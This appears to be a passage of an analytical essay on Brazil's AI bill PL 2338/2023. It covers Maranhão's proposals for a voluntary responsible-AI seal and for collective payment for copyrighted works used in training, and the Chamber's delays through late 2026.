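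The witnesses disagreed about whether the bill would make the problem worse. Neumann predicted that governance could cost more than the AI project itself, but gave no supporting data. Paula Guedes, speaking for the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, cited a European Commission study of the EU's AI Act. The study estimated that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk and that the rules would add 5% to 10% to their costs, or almost nothing in sectors that already had similar duties. These figures are more useful than Neumann's prediction, though they are forecasts for European companies under a different law.

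Rodrigo Badaró of the Brazilian bar association pointed out that billions were going into AI abroad while Brazil, which had no AI law, attracted very little. This suggests light regulation alone doesn't bring investment, but it doesn't show that the bill would. Bioni had made a related argument in 2023, just before Maranhão spoke. He said innovation was more like a marathon than a 100-metre race and people wouldn't adopt AI without guarantees they could trust.

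Most of Maranhão's proposals don't conflict with this view. Congress could change procurement rules and direct public funds to AI while keeping every right in the bill.

### A voluntary seal for responsible AI

In his slides for a 2024 Senate seminar, Maranhão questioned the design of PL 2338/2023. He called it a "traditional" model, in which the state imposes risk-management rules from outside, in the name of people's rights, and punishes companies that break them. He traced this way of thinking to the modern state and pointed to other sources of binding rules, such as international contracts, certification schemes and the terms of use of digital platforms.

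He proposed a voluntary scheme in which private bodies would certify companies and the state would validate the arrangement. Companies that passed would receive a responsible-AI seal. He called this, together with investment rules, an "alternative or preparatory regulation", so it isn't clear whether the seal would replace the bill's duties or come before them.

Maranhão wanted companies to be committed to managing risk, and a company that only fears a fine may do the paperwork and little else. Private standards can also change faster than public ones. Marcos Ferrari, who represented telecoms operators at the July 2024 hearing, said that his sector needed about four months to write a self-regulation standard, while some regulators' rules took more than two years. Ferrari was speaking for companies that wanted to regulate themselves, but the difference in speed is plausible.

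Companies that already manage their risks well are among the most likely to seek a seal, since it would cost them little. So are companies that sell to cautious buyers such as hospitals and banks. The government could create more demand by preferring certified products when it buys AI. That would fit with the procurement reform Maranhão wanted, although he doesn't connect the two in his slides.

A company with a badly tested product has little reason to apply for a voluntary seal, and its customers may not care. An employer chooses the software that screens job applications, but the applicants are harmed by its mistakes and can't switch to another program. Existing law would protect them only in part, and the seal wouldn't fill that gap. As Maranhão himself had pointed out with Marco Almada in 2023, the LGPD's right to review doesn't apply when a recruiter makes the final decision based on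 a program's advice.

The government's own use of AI also suggests that voluntary checks aren't enough. At the July 2024 hearing, Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil, which monitors public spending and integrity, described a survey the group carried out in 2020 with Northwestern University. The researchers used freedom-of-information requests and questionnaires to find AI tools, mostly in the federal government. For 56% of the tools, nobody had considered possible bias during development and use, and 47% had no measure of effectiveness.

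The survey shows how often public bodies skipped basic checks before Brazil had an AI law, though an unchecked tool isn't necessarily biased and companies may behave differently. The survey is also a reason to attach conditions to easier procurement, because otherwise the government may buy more tools without knowing whether they work.

In testimony in 2023, Bioni argued that a principle against discrimination is of little use if people have no right to an explanation and companies have no duty to assess the impact of their systems. On this view, PL 2338/2023 needs its detailed, binding rules to make its principles enforceable.

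Maranhão's amendments to PL 21/2020 had combined the two approaches by setting mandatory duties for companies with high-risk systems and letting them use a certificate to help prove that they had met those duties. This gave companies a stronger reason to seek certification and still protected people from companies that didn't. The Commission's draft already allowed the authority to approve codes of good practice, so Congress could add a seal to PL 2338/2023 without removing any of its duties.

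## Copyright, AI training and the bill in the Chamber since 2025

The bill that reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 would make AI companies pay for the copyrighted works they use in training. That September, Maranhão presented an alternative to the Chamber special committee. Under his plan, companies could train on any work without permission, but those selling systems that might replace human authors would owe a share of their revenue to cultural organisations.

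### What the Senate's text requires

Articles 62 to 66 of the bill cover copyright. Developers must publish a summary of the protected works they used, and rights holders can forbid the use of their works. Article 65, as quoted in a presentation on the website of the Câmara dos Deputados (the Chamber), requires anyone who uses protected works for data mining, training or development to pay the rights holders. A novelist who found her books in a company's summary could refuse further use or negotiate a fee.

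The detail in the summary would determine how much she could find out. In his slides for the Câmara dos Deputados, Sérgio Branco, a director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, suggested a minimum technical standard, such as machine-readable metadata.

Article 63 makes an exception for research. According to the Ministry of Culture's presentation to the Câmara dos Deputados on 2 September 2025, scientific and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries may use protected works to research and develop AI if the use isn't commercial and meets certain other conditions.

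Articles 29 to 33 of the bill also set separate duties for general-purpose and generative models, and these overlap with the copyright rules. Fenaj, the national federation of journalists, pointed this out at a hearing on 10 September, recorded in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). Under Article 30, developers may use only lawfully collected data and must publish a summary of their training data.

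### Maranhão's case for collective payment

Maranhão began with three aims that he thought everyone shared: fair pay for authors, a place for Brazilian culture in AI systems, and freedom to innovate. He argued that these aims conflict only if the law requires paying authors separately for each work.

He said training extracts patterns from a large body of works and doesn't exploit the expression of any one of them. A model trained on thousands of samba lyrics, for instance, would be much the same without any single song. Copyright protects a particular work's expression, not its style, so he called it "questionable" whether training infringes anyone's rights.

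But a developer has to copy the lyrics to extract anything from them. As Branco reminded the deputies in his slides, Brazilian copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work, in whole or in part. US courts can excuse some copying as fair use, a flexible defence that depends partly on the copying's purpose and its effect on the market. The Ministry of Culture told the committee that Brazil has no such defence.

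In his slides, Maranhão surveys copyright lawsuits against AI companies. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, the two sides were still gathering evidence and disputing which logs OpenAI had to preserve. In a case against Anthropic, the judge had found that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but that storing pirated ones was piracy. A judge in a case against Meta had found no infringement for lack of evidence, but accepted that competition from AI could in theory weaken a fair use defence. In Brazil, the newspaper Folha had asked for an urgent order in August 2025 to stop OpenAI from using its content. The cases support his view that the law is unsettled, but the US rulings are a poor guide to how a Brazilian court would decide, because Brazilian law has no fair use defence.

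Maranhão also objected to the cost of a work-by-work system, in which a developer must identify each work, pay for it and keep track of who has consented before knowing whether anyone will buy the product. Courts might have to set the price, and they could read the research exception narrowly. He feared that companies would pay only for famous authors and large catalogues, and that Brazilian consumers would face higher prices.

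The licensing deals on his slides partly support him. OpenAI had signed agreements with the Financial Times and Axel Springer, and Amazon with The New York Times, so large publishers can license their work, but a self-published poet is in a weaker position. There were exceptions, such as a Microsoft programme that invited individual HarperCollins authors to license their non-fiction books.

But he overstated the contrast with the Senate's text. The Ministry of Culture expected that companies would usually pay through collective management under the bill, as in music streaming. One organisation would license many works at once and share out the money, so companies wouldn't have to negotiate with every author.

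Maranhão favored paying authors. He argued that generative AI wouldn't exist without human works, that it now competes with their authors at almost no cost, and that developers will need new human work in future. He based his case on distributive justice and cultural policy, so it doesn't depend on whether training infringes copyright.

### The two draft articles

He offered the committee two articles, Y and Z. Article Y would permit training on literary and artistic works without authorisation, as long as developers disclosed where the data came from. Users and developers would still be liable if they used a system to infringe copyright, as when a user prompts it to reproduce a particular song. Maranhão was also concerned about systems built to imitate a single author, and mentioned the Rembrandt project, which used AI to produce a new painting in Rembrandt's style.

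Article Z covers developers and distributors of systems on the market that may replace human literary or artistic works. They would have to pay collective cultural organisations "fair remuneration" based on the revenue from those systems, and the organisations would use it to support literary and artistic production in Brazil. The draft doesn't set a rate, and it leaves the criteria for payment and for state supervision of the organisations to later regulations.

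To see how this differs from licensing, suppose a company earns R$100 million a year from a music generator and the rate is 2% (both figures are invented). The company would pay R$2 million a year into a fund. A research group that gave its model away would pay nothing, because it would have no revenue.

Now suppose the company had to license ten million works at R$1 each before it began. It would pay R$10 million, plus the cost of finding the rights holders, before making a sale, and it couldn't recover the money if the product failed.

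The fund in this example would give authors only 20 centavos per work each year. At the same revenue, it would take five years to match the R$10 million from licences. If annual revenue rose to R$1 billion, the fund would receive R$20 million a year and exceed the licence total in the first year. Authors would therefore share the risk that the product fails, as well as the gains if it succeeds.

Article Z would also work better than licensing when companies train their models abroad. Branco warned that they could do this without paying for copyright, and that Brazil would be left without competitive models of its own. A company couldn't avoid a charge on its sales in Brazil by moving its training. The Ministry of Culture instead proposed, in slides for an August 2026 hearing (Senado Federal, *Impactos na Comunicação Social do PL 2338/2023*, 2026), that payment be due even for training done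 abroad. That would be harder to enforce, since someone would have to find out which works a foreign company had used.

### Problems with the proposal

Maranhão said that courts, not the law, should decide whether AI developers infringe copyright. Yet Article Y would settle much of that question by making training lawful. Judges would still rule on outputs, and perhaps on training that predates the law. A bill that created the fund without addressing whether training is legal would fit his principle better, but it wouldn't give developers the legal certainty he wanted for them. The Senate's text isn't neutral either, because the right to refuse and the duty to pay are both based on the premise that training uses something that belongs to the author.

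In October 2023 he had also told the Senate AI committee to let the courts decide who, if anyone, is the author of a work made with AI. That question is separate from whether a developer needs permission to train on other people's songs, because it determines only who owns a generated song. Neither of his draft articles deals with authorship, so his position is consistent with the proposal.

A more serious problem is consent, because a songwriter who objected to AI on principle couldn't keep her lyrics out of a training set. *Parecer na Indicação nº 80/2025* (2025), an opinion from the Brazilian lawyers' institute (IAB), argues that Article 5 of the Constitution gives authors exclusive control over their works. The presentation to the Chamber that quoted Article 65 based the right to refuse on the same guarantee. If the Supreme Court accepted this argument, it could strike down Article Y,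 and developers would again face the uncertainty that Maranhão wanted to end.

The Ministry of Culture raised another legal obstacle, the "three-step test" for exceptions to copyright. An exception must cover only special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and not unreasonably harm the author's interests. The Ministry said text and data mining fails two of the three. Payments from a fund could reduce the harm to authors, but a permission that covers every work and every kind of training is hard to describe as a special case.

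Article Y is also broader than the foreign rules in Maranhão's slides. The EU allows companies to mine works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. The UK's exception covered only non-commercial research. Its proposed replacement would allow commercial mining but require lawful access and let rights holders opt out. Article Y has neither condition, so it's unclear whether a developer could train on pirated books. Congress could require lawful access without changing much else in his plan. An opt-out would be more disruptive, because developers would again have to track which authors had refused.

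Someone must also decide how to share the money. Article Z directs it to cultural production in general, so a novelist whose books were in the training data might receive nothing while a new theatre group got a grant. This makes sense as cultural policy, but it doesn't compensate authors for the use of their work. If the organisations distributed money by popularity, they would recreate the bias towards famous authors that Maranhão wanted to avoid. The Senate's system could also leave authors unpaid, because it pays rights holders, who, as Branco noted, aren't always the authors.

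Slides from August 2026 on the Senado Federal website contain a proposal much like Maranhão's. Large commercial providers of generative AI would pay a levy because their products can replace human work, and the rate would rise with their size or revenue. The money would go into public funds, partly because collecting societies don't represent all authors. This would help authors who belong to no society but also give the government more say over who gets paid. The slides leave open whether the levy should apply to subscriptions or gross revenue.

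Maranhão's draft has a similar gap. A general chatbot can write both poems and spreadsheet formulas, and Article Z doesn't specify whether all its revenue counts. It also doesn't specify whether the charge covers worldwide sales or only those in Brazil. A large company could also offer a song generator for free to attract customers to its other services. It might then pay very little, even if the generator took a lot of work from musicians.

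### Artists, developers and the Senate's text

Many artists wanted the Chamber to keep the Senate's rules. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* reports that the singer Marisa Monte called for clear copyright rules in 2024 and that other artists joined the campaign. On the day of the Senate vote, a group including the singer Marina Sena and the actor Paulo Betti met Pacheco to support the bill, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*. One member of the group said AI was doing great harm to copyright. Monte later called the Senate's approval a significant step for Brazilian creators, in *Creators Celebrate Brazil's Senate Approval of AI Bill* by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies.

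Their best argument is that the right to refuse gives authors bargaining power. A company that wants the work has to make an offer, and a licensing market can develop. Under Maranhão's plan, authors would depend on a rate set by the government, and AI companies would lobby to keep it low.

Fenaj wanted mandatory payment and full disclosure of training data. It told the committee that Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, an 18% fall. Most of that decline came before generative AI was in wide use, so it shows that journalists were already vulnerable, not that AI had replaced them. The campaign for payment continued in 2026 with *Direito autoral é insumo para a IA generativa e deve ser remunerado* (Menezes and Souza, 2026), which argued that copyright is an input to generative AI and that companies must pay for it. Margareth Menezes is a singer who became culture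 minister in 2023, and Marcos Souza works on copyright at the ministry.

Dora Kaufman, who studies the social effects of AI, gave the committee the opposite warning on 16 September 2025. According to *Informação Técnica*, a summary by Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, she said that Articles 62 to 66, as they stood, could mean the death of generative AI in Brazil. She thought the articles would hurt creators too, since many of them used AI tools heavily while opposing AI. She also said that models needed training in Portuguese to work well and to preserve Brazilian culture.

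Technology associations had similarly said before the Senate vote that the copyright rules "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible", according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Rio Times describes the duty to pay as stricter than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States.

The summary of Kaufman's testimony includes no cost estimate, and "death" is probably too strong. Brazilians could keep using foreign models unless the rules led companies to withdraw them. The danger to Brazilian developers is more plausible, because a start-up can't spread licence fees over customers around the world. The same concern underlies Maranhão's earlier argument for investment in Brazilian foundation models.

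At the same hearing, Jonathan Goudinho of IBM raised problems for model developers besides copyright. He said the duties in Articles 29 to 33 also applied to open, free models, whatever their purpose or the developer's size. He accepted that some of them would get simpler rules under the bill, but those rules would depend on later regulation. Goudinho also objected to making the developer share responsibility for the algorithmic impact assessment. Like Bioni, he thought the risk depended on how a model is used, which only the company using it controls. He wanted developers to give these companies the information they need for a proper assessment.

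### The bill in December 2026

The special committee held its hearings in 2025, with Luisa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, but then seems to have stalled. Interspace Music's *Brazil's AI Bill Would Let Rightsholders Block Training Data*, an article on a music trade site, reported in 2026 that the committee hadn't met since the previous November.

In early June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted the committee to vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Ribeiro hadn't finished his report, that other bills were blocking the agenda and that Motta still had to talk to the Senate. Startupi's *Congresso adia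 fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections.

In July, during the delay, the IAB discussed the possibility that the Chamber would delete the copyright section. On 3 August, Congress's advisory council on communications held a hearing on the bill while still waiting for Ribeiro's report, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Branco told the council that transparency about training data was essential, but that the rules shouldn't discourage companies from developing models in Brazil.

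On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 5 November it was still in the Chamber and still included the duty to pay rights holders, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026) reports that the Chamber passed a separate technology bill, on competition in digital markets, on 3 December.

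As of early December, there was no news of a report from Ribeiro or a vote on PL 2338/2023. The bill before the Chamber therefore still contained the Senate's articles on copyright and general-purpose AI, and Maranhão's two articles were still only a suggestion. If the deputies change the bill, it will have to go back to the Senate, which is why Motta wanted an agreement with the senators first.
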